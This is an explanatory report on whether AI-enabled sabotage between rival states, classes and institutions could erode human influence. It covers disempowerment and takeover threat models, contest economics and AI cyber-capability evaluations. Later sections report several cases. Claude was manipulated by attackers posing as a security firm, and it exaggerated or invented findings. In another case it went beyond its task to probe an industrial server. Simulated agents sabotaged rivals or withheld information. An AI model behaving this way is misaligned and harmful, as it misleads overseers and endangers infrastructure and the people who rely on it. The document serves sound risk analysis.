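# Loss of human influence through AI-driven sabotage and rivalry between states, classes and institutions

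## The claim and where it comes from

The claim is that AI-driven sabotage and rivalry between states, social classes and institutions could cause people to lose influence over their own societies, even if nobody intended this and no AI system seized power. These groups already compete, and each could use AI to damage what its rivals depend on, including power and water supplies, public debate, courts, government agencies and the rivals' own AI projects. According to the claim, the damage could accumulate until people in general could no longer change what their economies and governments do.

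*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) finds that discussion of catastrophic risk from AI centres on two scenarios. One is deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and new bioweapons. The other is an AI system with goals of its own that acts abruptly to secure a decisive advantage over people. The sabotage claim involves deliberate attackers, as the misuse scenario does, but none of them wants a general loss of human influence. The claim therefore depends on the argument that many separate injuries lead to that loss.

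### The four links

According to that argument, rivals gain from damaging one another, and AI makes the damage easier to inflict, so there is more of it. Damaged societies then either hand over to machines more of the functions that people used to perform, or lose the ability to make decisions together. The argument concludes that the resulting loss of human influence cannot be reversed.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Rivals may lose more from retaliation or forgone trade than they gain by crippling a neighbour. AI may help a power grid's defenders at least as much as its attackers. A city whose water plant is attacked may send engineers back to the manual valves instead of buying an autonomous controller, and its council may agree more easily after the attack than before. A government that automated half its offices in an emergency may hire people again once it ends.

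The chain needs all four links to hold, so it is less likely than any one of them alone. If each link has a 50% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 6% chance; at 80% per link, it has about a 41% chance. These percentages are made up, only to show how fast the combined probability falls. But people could also lose influence without any sabotage, so a broken link would refute this claim without showing that people will stay in charge.

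Sabotage here means deliberately damaging a rival's ability to function. A chipmaker sabotages a competitor by corrupting its design files, but not by designing a faster processor, even though that also hurts the competitor. An institution is a lasting organisation or procedure through which people decide or settle things, such as a court, an agency, an election, a firm or a journal. A class is a group defined by its source of income and power, and the two that matter most are owners of capital and people who live by their work.

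Loss of human influence means that people in general become unable to change what the economy, the state and other large systems do, whether or not anyone planned it. Loss of control is the end state in which no group of people can redirect or stop the systems that run society, or regain the ability to do so. This is a much stronger condition than loss of influence. A junta that ignores its population has taken away most people's influence, but the generals can still change course. Damage does not necessarily lead to either condition. A blackout caused by a hostile state may kill people and cost billions, but whether it brings either condition closer depends on what people do afterwards.

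### Collapse, rule by a few, rule by AI systems

Three quite different outcomes go under the name of losing control.

In a collapse, people lose their influence because the grid, the payment system and the ministries work only in places or not at all. Nobody is in control, since neither a president nor an AI can direct the country as a whole. If the survivors can rebuild, the collapse is a disaster but not yet loss of control in the strict sense.

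Under rule by a few people, officials or owners direct working AI systems that do the policing, administration and production. Nearly everyone else has lost influence and the means to push back. But people still hold control, and they may relent, quarrel or lose power.

Under rule by AI systems, institutions keep operating but no person can redirect them. This need not look like conquest, and Kulveit and colleagues describe nations where people nominally hold sovereignty and even vote, but high-level decisions are no longer connected to citizens or politicians. They note that the debate often concerns AI concentrating power in a small group of humans, and they ask readers to consider separately the possibility that people effectively hand power to the AI systems.

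*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar division by Bales (2024). Bales distinguishes domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over people, disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in determining humanity's future, and incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what they want. Incapacitation is the closest of the three to what sabotage would do directly, and it does not require AI systems to rule over people.

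The difference matters because the four links do not all lead to the same outcome. A society that delegates decisions to AI systems while under attack moves towards rule by those systems, while one that can no longer make decisions moves towards collapse. A contest in sabotage may also have a winner. If one state or class disables its rivals and keeps control of its own AI systems, the result is rule by a few. However bad that is for everyone else, it contradicts the claim that nobody ends up in control.

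### Gradual disempowerment

The sabotage claim most closely resembles an argument that Kulveit and colleagues built from six claims. Predecessors of that argument include Paul Christiano's 2019 account of slow-rolling failure and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2024 hypothesis of accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms wear down a society's resilience.

Their first claim is that large societal systems such as economies and governments are roughly aligned with people, in the sense that they broadly reward and produce what people want, although nothing about these systems guarantees it. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that the same systems also produce wars and pollution, so the rough alignment holds on net.

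The second claim is that people keep the systems aligned in two ways. They exercise explicit control when they vote, choose what to buy, strike or boycott. They exercise implicit control because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century, so the American economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Coffee reaches the shops without a vote because farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply it, mostly out of self-interest, to customers who have money because they too do useful work. States similarly depend on their citizens for taxes and soldiers, among other things. Implicit control is easy to overlook, according to the paper, because nobody has ever seen its absence.

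The third claim is that if the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken and outcomes may drift away from what people want. The fourth is that where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. The fifth is that the systems depend on one another, so trouble spreads, as when firms use economic power to influence regulation, and so gain more economic power. The sixth is that if the drift goes far enough, especially in several systems at once, people end up disempowered, unable to command resources or influence outcomes. The authors call this an existential catastrophe, since with enough disempowerment people might not even be able to feed themselves. In a milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich while their share in decisions shrinks towards nothing.

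In this argument, people lose influence because machines replace them. Machines become more competitive than people in almost every function, and those who insist on keeping people lose to those who do not. Rivalry between states plays a part, since countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind countries that give more power to AI systems. The harm comes from rivals performing better and does not require sabotage.

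The sabotage claim adds another cause of delegation to machines. Replacement should go furthest where machines outperform people in ordinary conditions, but sabotage could push a society to delegate even where machines are no better than people used to be, because an attack has left the human service unable to cope or because defenders think only a machine can respond in time.

Two of the six claims carry over almost unchanged. If competition already rewards harming a competitor, then AI that follows incentives more effectively will do more harm. If societal systems depend on one another, harm to one can reach the rest. The quietness of gradual disempowerment does not carry over. Kulveit and colleagues expect growth and apparent prosperity to mask the shift in power, which helps explain why people might not resist. Sabotage, however, tends to be noticed, even when the saboteur is not, and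 people who know they are under attack often resist, so the third link of the chain has a real weakness.

If replacing people with AI is enough by itself to cause gradual disempowerment, sabotage could still contribute in two ways. It could wreck the courts, elections or public debate through which people would otherwise have managed to organise against replacement. Fear of attack could also make governments hand functions to AI systems years before the systems could perform them well enough. Otherwise, sabotage is probably a harm that accompanies gradual disempowerment rather than a cause of it.

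The older argument is far from settled. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, and it lists objections. If people avoid the other dangers of AI, advanced AI may help them deal with this one. AI systems that are not scheming against people may cause some disempowerment without causing an existential catastrophe. A future in which benevolent AI systems manage society might also be good. Rivalry somewhat weakens the first objection, because a saboteur needs an AI system that faithfully serves its owner. The objection still has some force, since such systems would help defenders too.

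### Sorting risks by who is responsible

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sorted the risks that AI poses to whole societies by accountability. They asked whose actions led to the risk, whether the actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from safety engineering, where an engineer drawing a fault tree starts with the condition to avoid and divides it into cases that together cover every possibility. Critch and Russell admit that covering every case does not make a taxonomy useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case.

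Their tree yields six types of risk. In the first, no single institution is primarily responsible for the technology. The other five involve a technology with identifiable creators: its impact is bigger than they expected, its impact is worse than they expected, they are indifferent to the harm, criminals turn it into a weapon, or states do.

Diffuse responsibility is the type that has drawn most interest from people who worry about gradual loss of control. The real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than a trillion dollars within minutes. People intervened and reversed the damage. In the fictional example, which Critch and Russell call the Production Web, competition, without any sabotage, leads to a loss of control that people cannot reverse. Companies adopt software that assists managers,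 then software that replaces them, and those that insist on human workers fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing come to trade mainly with each other, until together they can run without outside input. By the time people are sure that these firms no longer serve them, the facilities are too well secured, and too necessary for basic needs, to switch off.

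Sabotage falls under more than one branch of this tree. A single attack is a deliberate act, so it belongs under weaponisation by criminals or by states. No one party causes the accumulated harm of many attacks, so that harm belongs under diffuse responsibility. An employer who uses AI to cripple a trade union without breaking any law is harder to place, though indifference to harm is perhaps the closest heading. Courts and armies can threaten an attacker, but they have no one to threaten when the harm is the combined result of forty parties' actions. For diffuse risks, the paper calls for institutions that oversee the worldwide behaviour of algorithms and assess whether humanity can still shut them down or redirect them. Rivals sabotaging each other would have to give such an institution the information an attacker would most like to have.

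Critch and Russell come closest to the sabotage claim when they remark that many separate optimising processes, whether AI systems or teams of people and AI, could end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma, "each undoing the others' efforts by pursuing its own". In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each party does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. The remark is weaker than the sabotage claim because parties can undo one another's work without meaning to. Critch and Russell do not develop it further, but use it to argue for a formal theory of how multiple AI systems could serve many people at once.

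### What it means to be in control

Chin and colleagues complain that writers on loss of control seldom define control, and that most of them mean losing control of an AI system, usually because human oversight fails to constrain it. They instead define control as people's ability to "set and get goals", which means choosing realistic goals that would not come about anyway and then reliably achieving them. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, or the result of an honest lottery, because nobody can reliably win one.

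On this account, anyone who is to be in control needs four things. They must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need what the cybernetician Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means enough capacity to counter the disturbances the environment produces. And the parts of the system they rely on must pursue goals that fit theirs well enough.

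This definition suits the sabotage claim better than the usual one. An attack can disrupt sensing, prevent decisions, or cause more disturbances than anyone can respond to, and people then lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues point out that several parties can lose control at once, so one side's loss need not be the other's gain. They also imagine a government whose AI monitoring of a border becomes unreliable. It sends in troops while engineers repair the system, and the neighbouring state takes this for an act of aggression. The response to a modest, repairable fault has then done more than the fault itself to create the risk of a war that neither side wanted.

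The definition is also very broad. Under it, a person who misses a train and a government that loses an election have each lost some control. Such losses vary in who loses control and at what level, and people often regain it. Most acts of sabotage are presumably survivable on their own, though several together could be too many. The end state in the present claim is far narrower because it requires that no group of people can redirect the systems that matter or recover the ability to do so.

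Humanity has no central authority and no agreed objectives, so it is fair to ask whether it has any control to lose as a whole, and some authors deny that it does. Chin and colleagues answer with the example of the ozone layer. People detected that it was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and carried out the ban well enough for the layer to begin recovering. This control was modest, and it depended on agreement between states that competed over many other things. They leave to further work the case in which other parties react to what one does. That case is central to sabotage, because a rival can study the defence and strike again.

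## Why rivals choose to damage each other

Rivals can gain from damaging one another. Economists have worked out when this is true by studying contests, in which people spend resources to win a prize and lose what they spent whether or not they win. Wars, elections, lawsuits and promotions fit this description fairly well. If only the ranking counts, a contestant can get ahead either by performing better or by making a rival perform worse.

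*Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) applied this idea to the workplace. A large bonus for the best salesperson gives sales staff a reason to work harder, but also a reason to keep a client's phone number from a colleague. Lazear concluded that when pay depends on comparisons between workers, smaller gaps reduce this behaviour, so narrowing pay gaps somewhat is efficient even though the best workers may resent it.

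The American economist Thorstein Veblen described sabotage as an everyday business practice in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921). He defined it as the "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency", a phrase he borrowed from the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. Workers do this when they go slow or strike, and owners do it when they lock workers out or run a factory at half capacity to keep prices up. Veblen was writing just after the First World War, when countries were short of food, clothing and fuel, yet factories stood idle because their owners doubted that full production would be profitable. He counted governments as saboteurs too, since tariffs hold back foreign goods and wartime censors had held back news and mail.

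Veblen's meaning is broader than the one used here. An owner who idles a factory to keep prices up is not trying to damage a rival's ability to function, although an owner who locks out a union may be. But two of his observations still apply. He thought that most sabotage was quiet, legal delay and obstruction, and that only a small part was violent. He also noticed that firms working at cross-purposes together hold back a great deal of output, although nobody plans the total.

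### Two rivals and one prize

In an illustrative model made for this report, two equal rivals, A and B, compete for a prize worth V. Each buys productive effort x at a price of 1 per unit and sabotage s at a price of c per unit. A's surviving output is x_A/(1 + s_B), and B's is x_B/(1 + s_A), so one unit of sabotage halves the victim's output and four units cut it to a fifth. Each rival's chance of winning is its share of the total surviving output.

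After some rearranging, A's chance of winning is

p = x_A(1 + s_A) / [x_A(1 + s_A) + x_B(1 + s_B)]

and A's net payoff is pV − x_A − c·s_A. A does best to keep buying effort until one more unit adds exactly 1 to its expected winnings, and to keep buying sabotage until one more unit adds exactly c. Differentiating p turns these two rules into equations:

V·p(1 − p)/x_A = 1

V·p(1 − p)/(1 + s_A) = c

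B faces the same equations. Equal rivals each win half the time, so p(1 − p) is 1/4, and the solution is

x = V/4 and s = V/(4c) − 1.

Surviving output is V/4 divided by V/(4c), which is c. The net payoff is V/2 − V/4 − (V/4 − c), which is also c. Neither A nor B can do better by changing its own mix of effort and sabotage while the other keeps to these amounts. If c is higher than V/4, sabotage is not worthwhile, and output and payoff both stay at V/4.

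With a prize of 100, the results are as follows.

| Price of sabotage | Effort per side | Sabotage per side | Money spent on sabotage per side | Surviving output per side | Net payoff per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 25 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 1 | 1 |

Each side wins half the time in every row, even when the price of sabotage falls from 25 to 1 and the rivals destroy 96% of what they produce. Both would prefer a high price, but each would be worse off if it alone stopped sabotaging. So if AI lowers the price of attacks, the attackers' benefit may be temporary while the damage lasts.

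Suppose each unit of sabotage carries a probability q of a penalty P. The expected price per unit is then c + qP, and sabotage stops once that price reaches V/4. With a prize of 100, a price of 5 before penalties and a penalty of 100, it stops when q reaches (25 − 5)/100, or 0.2. At q = 0.1, the expected price is 15, and each side's surviving output still rises from 5 to 15.

In practice q depends largely on attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to respond. In this model, cheaper attacks require only slightly better attribution. If the price of sabotage falls from 5 to 1, the required q rises from 0.2 to 0.24, and even if sabotage is free it reaches only 0.25. The size of the prize matters much more. With a prize of 1,000 and everything else unchanged, the required q is 2.45. Because q cannot exceed 1, even certain punishment would not stop the sabotage.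 Rivals who believe they are competing for something enormous, such as permanent dominance through AI, are therefore harder to deter than rivals who have only acquired cheaper weapons.

### Experiments on prizes and penalties

Saboteurs hide what they do, so good data on sabotage are scarce. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) described the literature as relatively small. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where experimenters can see every move, and from sport, where referees record fouls.

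Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, recruited 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt and put them in groups of four for 30 rounds. One student played the employer and chose the total pay and the gap between the winner's prize and the losers'. The other three then chose an effort level from 0 to 100 and a sabotage level from 0 to 50. Sabotage reduced the output of both competitors and cost more than the same amount of effort. Luck changed each player's output by up to 60 points in either direction.

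Sabotage rose with the gap between the prizes, as contest theory implies, but about half as steeply as predicted for players who care only about money. Each extra point of prize gap added 0.041 points of sabotage, compared with a predicted 0.083. Effort rose by 0.110 points instead of the predicted 0.292, a proportionally larger shortfall, so a bigger prize gap raised output much less than predicted.

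The students' behavior also depended on wording and communication, which the theory leaves out. In the basic version, the instructions called the two choices "A" and "B", and average sabotage was 9.5. When the instructions called sabotage by its name, the average fell to 7.1. When all four players could send each other messages, it fell to 4.4, and output more than doubled, from 15.4 to 34.7. With messages, employers also chose equal pay 60% of the time, roughly twice as often as before. People who can talk may therefore agree to lower the stakes of the contest, an option the two rivals in the model lack.

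Evidence from judo suggests that rivals sabotage each other more when the penalty is weaker. A judo referee gives a penalty called a shido to a fighter who blocks an attack unfairly, for example by bending back the opponent's fingers to break a grip. Until 2009, a fighter's first shido gave the opponent a small score, but the judo federation then reduced it to a warning. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) compared 1,422 fights at the world championships of 2007 and 2009. The average number of shidos per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99, and the share of fighters with none fell from 66.3% to 42.3%.

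This is good evidence that penalties affect how much people sabotage their rivals, although it covers only two championships, and other things may have changed between them. More than two in five fighters never used the one offence they could commit without penalty. Some of them probably won or lost before it would have been useful, but others may have held back because of norms of fair play.

Neither study is much like a conflict between governments. The students were playing for about 19 euros each, and the judo fighters had three referees watching from a few metres away. In most real sabotage, q is far lower than on a judo mat. It seems reasonable to trust the direction of these results (more sabotage for bigger prizes and lower prices) but not to assume that the effects would be the same size outside these two settings.

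In the model, effort stays at 25 however bad the sabotage gets, which looks doubtful in light of other research. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe an experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm in which people who expected competitors to mark down their work made less effort. The total loss would then be larger than in the table, since people would also produce less. In lobbying, sabotage may have the opposite effect on effort. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, studied lobbyists who can either promote their own case or undermine a competitor's, and found that the possibility of sabotage may increase lobbying and the share of the prize that the contestants waste on winning it.

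### Repeated dealings

The rivals in the model meet once, whereas states, firms and unions usually deal with each other for decades. Suppose A and B compete for the prize of 100 every year, sabotage costs 5, and neither has used it so far. Each earns 25 a year. If A breaks the truce with its best mix of effort and sabotage, it wins about 74% of the time and nets about 41 that year. B then retaliates, both sabotage every year, and A earns 5 a year. A gains from breaking the truce only if it values next year's earnings at less than about 45% of this year's.

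Most governments and firms are more patient than that, so repetition is a serious objection to the pessimistic result. Cheaper attacks weaken the objection, because they increase the gain from breaking a truce faster than the harm from retaliation, but they do not remove it. At a price of 1, the truce-breaker nets about 62 in the first year and 1 a year afterwards, and the truce holds only if each side values next year's payoff at 61% or more of this year's.

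The truce also depends on B knowing that A broke it. In laboratory contests, players who learn who sabotaged them retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation deters sabotage. But retaliation can provoke more retaliation, and some experiments have produced an escalating feud. If B blames the wrong party, or mistakes a breakdown for an attack, it could retaliate and start the conflict that the threat of retaliation had been preventing.

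Restraint also depends on rivals expecting to face each other again. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, messages stopped affecting sabotage in the last round, when there was no later round in which to retaliate. This is worrying if rivals come to believe that whoever loses the race to develop AI will be unable to retaliate. Even if that belief were wrong, they could start to act as if the last round were near.

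### Unequal rivals

The two rivals in the model are equally capable, and the solution fails if there is even a modest gap between them. At a price of 5, once one side gets roughly 25% more output from the same effort, the weaker side loses money by trying to keep up and would rather quit. But if it quits, the stronger side can reduce its effort, which makes it profitable for the weaker side to return, so the contest never settles into a steady level of effort and sabotage.

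Balafoutas and colleagues found that judo fighters with lower world rankings committed more shidos, and that higher-ranked fighters were more often the victims. A weaker fighter has less to gain from an honest attack, and a shido can at least prevent a knockout. In contests between three or more people, the strongest tends to draw the most sabotage for a different reason. Sabotaging the weakest competitor hardly helps anyone who will still lose to the leader.

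People who expect sabotage may hold back early in a long contest to avoid becoming the leader, and the most able may not enter. A leading AI project would be an obvious target by this reasoning. It could try to hide its progress to keep rivals from learning whom to target, but rivals who cannot see how far ahead it is may assume that its lead is very large.

The pattern has exceptions. A strong contestant may want to eliminate a weak one while doing so still takes little effort, or may attack the weakest member of a rival team if the rest of the team depends on that member. Similarly, attackers can stop a factory by hitting a poorly defended machine that the rest of the production line needs.

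### Damage that comes back

In the model, A loses nothing when B's output falls, apart from what it spent on the sabotage. But real rivals often depend on the same things. A firm that disables a competitor's cloud provider may use the same provider, and a country that causes a financial panic abroad may own the bonds that lose value.

Suppose the saboteur loses an extra amount d in this way for each unit of sabotage. The total loss per unit is then c + d, and sabotage stops when that reaches V/4. If the prize V is 100 and c is 5, a d of 20 is enough. This works like a penalty that applies every time, without anyone having to identify the attacker. Shared dependence may therefore protect better than threats where attribution is poor.

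Shared dependence deters sabotage only if the saboteur knows about it, and in complicated supply chains it may find out too late. Shared dependence also gives each side a reason to build its own separate systems first, if it expects a conflict. A country that moves its payments, chips and data centres out of a rival's reach may be trying only to protect itself, but it would also suffer less if it attacked. The case for sabotage is also weaker if the damage ruins the territory or market that the rivals are fighting over. The model overstates the case in such conflicts because its prize is fixed.

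### Third parties

Two rivals who cripple each other may both lose to a third. Konrad called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon because if A damages B, then C, D and E also gain without having to act. A gets only part of the benefit and would prefer somebody else to damage B.

Extending the model shows how strong this effect is. With n equal rivals competing for a prize V, the first unit of sabotage against one of them is worth V/n² to the saboteur. If the prize is 100, that is 25 with two rivals, about 11 with three and 4 with five. If sabotage costs 5, five rivals will leave each other alone, while two will destroy most of each other's output. If it costs only 1, each of the five also has reason to sabotage the others. A contest with more rivals is therefore safer only while sabotage remains fairly costly.

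The argument also assumes that the saboteur strikes one rival at a time. If a single attack can damage all the others, as with malware that spreads through software they share, no bystanders benefit. With five rivals, the first unit of such an attack is worth 16 instead of 4, well above a price of 5. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's earlier experiments, the number of contestants had almost no effect on how people behaved. This does not contradict Konrad, because each act of sabotage in those experiments hit every opponent and his reasoning did not apply.

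Bystanders who would gain from a fight may also want to start one. A third state could attack B, make it look like A's work, and wait for B to retaliate. This is another reason for caution about the deterrence threshold of 0.2, which assumes that penalties fall on the guilty party. If they often fall on the innocent, a rival that expects to be punished whether or not it attacks has less reason to refrain.

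### Sabotage without a payoff

Contest theory explains sabotage by what the saboteur stands to gain, but this cannot explain all of it. When the employer in Harbring and Irlenbusch's basic experiment offered everyone the same pay, sabotage could only cost a player money, yet it still averaged 5.7 instead of zero. Confusion may account for part of this, and so may spite or the wish to come first. Balafoutas and colleagues mention an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which people sabotaged each other for status when no money depended on the ranking.

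Something similar happens with AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task through many steps with little supervision. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) describes a simulation in which 50 agents, each running on a language model, submitted papers and reviewed one another's work for ten rounds. Ten of the agents belonged to two "rings" of five, whose members could favour each other's papers, and reviewers could also sabotage rivals' papers. With the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ring members took 75% or 80% of their opportunities to sabotage outsiders, depending on the simulation's rules, compared with 12% or 20% for reviewers outside the rings.

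A ring that wants as many acceptances as possible for its members has a reason to sabotage everyone else. The experimenters therefore told ring members to count only their own papers. They tested this under one of the two rules, and sabotage by ring members fell from 75% to 39%, but it remained more common than among other reviewers. Membership thus seems to matter apart from the incentive it creates. However, the experimenters had offered sabotage as an option, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents would think of it themselves.

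The agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) had even less reason to harm one another. Eight language models worked in groups where each agent needed information that others held. Agents lost nothing by sharing it, and they were told to maximise the group's success. Some models achieved about 80% of the best possible performance, but others achieved less than 20%, partly because agents withheld or delayed information that others needed. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative. The paper calls the withholding sabotage, but it is hard to know whether a language model that fails to send a message does so deliberately.

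These are simulations with no real-world stakes. But a penalty deters an attack only if whoever chooses the attack takes the penalty into account. A government could conclude that sabotage is not worth the risk and still have AI agents that commit it, and its rival would see the same damage whether or not the government had ordered it.

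## What AI adds to attacks on infrastructure

AI makes sabotage easier only if it helps with the difficult parts of an attack. In attacks on power stations and waterworks, the most difficult part has usually been the last step, when an intruder who already has access to the computers tries to make the machinery do something harmful.

### From an office computer to a pump

Attackers who want to damage a waterworks often choose a utility, research it and then break into its office network, perhaps with a password they tricked an employee into giving away. They collect more passwords and move from machine to machine until they find one that connects to the operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, switches and cooling systems. They then have to cross into that part of the network and work out what each controller does, how the plant responds when a setting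 changes, and how to cause harm before an automatic shutdown or an operator stops them. Some attackers can skip the office network because the utility has connected its controllers directly to the internet.

The early stages of an infrastructure attack look much like ordinary data theft, for which free tools and public instructions are plentiful. The last stages differ from plant to plant and are easy to get wrong. In 2017, hackers linked to Russia targeted the safety systems of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They could have caused a major accident, but their malware unexpectedly shut the plant down, according to *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a summary of a *Financial Times* analysis in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

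In an invented example, the office stages of an attack take three weeks and studying the plant takes twenty. An attacker who uses AI to finish the office stages in a day still needs about twenty weeks. AI's value to a saboteur therefore depends on how far into the attack it helps.

Most of the evidence concerns the early stages of an attack. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified the methods of attackers who had misused Claude, the AI model made by their employer, Anthropic. Over a year, Anthropic had banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity. The account holders used AI at stages ranging from reconnaissance to the final damage, but most often to write attack tools, which 67.3% of them did, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The data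 cover only people Anthropic caught, so the proportions may differ for attackers in general.

The cybersecurity company Frenos tested the later stages by asking ten models to plan attacks on simulated industrial systems. The three best commercial models produced a workable plan in about 90% of attempts, and the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) did so in 36%. But Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos supplied the information about the targets, and that the plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have, thereby skipping most of the stages above.

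### How far AI gets in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. It gives them self-contained hacking tasks, works out how long each task would take a human expert, and calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months for the best models, which is almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

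These figures have several weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests don't measure the upper limit of its ability. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a model that completed a task may not have solved it in the intended way.

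The results also depend heavily on how much computing a model may use. AISI measures this in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and its doubling times come from tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later in 2026, compares this with a limit of 50 million. With the higher limit, the task length for the best models rises from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper. Applied to a doubling time of 4.7 months, that increase would give about 2.9 months, but AISI did not make that calculation, and the 60% figure covers a shorter period than the 4.7-month estimate. The 14-hour figure also calls for caution because it exceeds the longest task in the set as of May, which took 12 hours. AISI's blog had announced no newer doubling time by late October 2026.

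Single tasks don't test whether a model can link many steps together, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, so the range covers the attack on the office network but no physical equipment.

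AISI reported in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10, though with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance. The spread to other models is clearer. By the summer, four publicly released closed models (ones that people can use only through the developer) had completed the attack, the best in 7 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to release it for anyone to download, completed the attack once in 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

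A second range, "Cooling Tower", does include operational technology. Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part in April, but the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in May. This is the best evidence that a model can get from office computers to industrial ones without help, although it comes from three successes in a simulation.

Both ranges are easier to attack than most real targets. Each attack starts with access to the network already in place, nobody is defending the network, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. The Last Ones also includes a deliberately built route to the goal, which a real network may not have. A simulation of industrial computers may also differ from a working plant, where engineers have modified equipment over decades and an operator can close a valve by hand.

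The lack of defenders on a test range matters more for some targets than others. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington says that many industrial sites do little more than list their equipment and trust that it is cut off from other networks, which it usually isn't. An undefended range may be a fair test of attacks on such sites. Well-defended sites still seem to be out of reach. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and found that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

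The tests also give some idea of price. One run at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. None of these four models completed the range, so these prices cover only part of an attack. The price c in the contest model also includes staff, initial access and everything else a saboteur pays for, and computing is now probably a small part of it.

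### What attackers have done with AI

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group persuaded Claude to take part by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

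Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

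PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported scepticism about the 80 to 90% figure. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and the same document argues that defenders need Claude because attackers can use it. Even if the figure is right, it measures AI's share of the work, not its share of the decisions. The campaign shows AI speeding up the office stages of attacks on real organisations. Because the group was after information, the campaign provides little evidence about physical damage.

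The next case came closer to physical equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them AI-written attack scripts.

While mapping the office network, Claude found a server that linked the office to the plant. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems, but Claude flagged the server as a valuable target without being asked and looked for ways in. It then ran an automated password-guessing attack, which failed. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* found no evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

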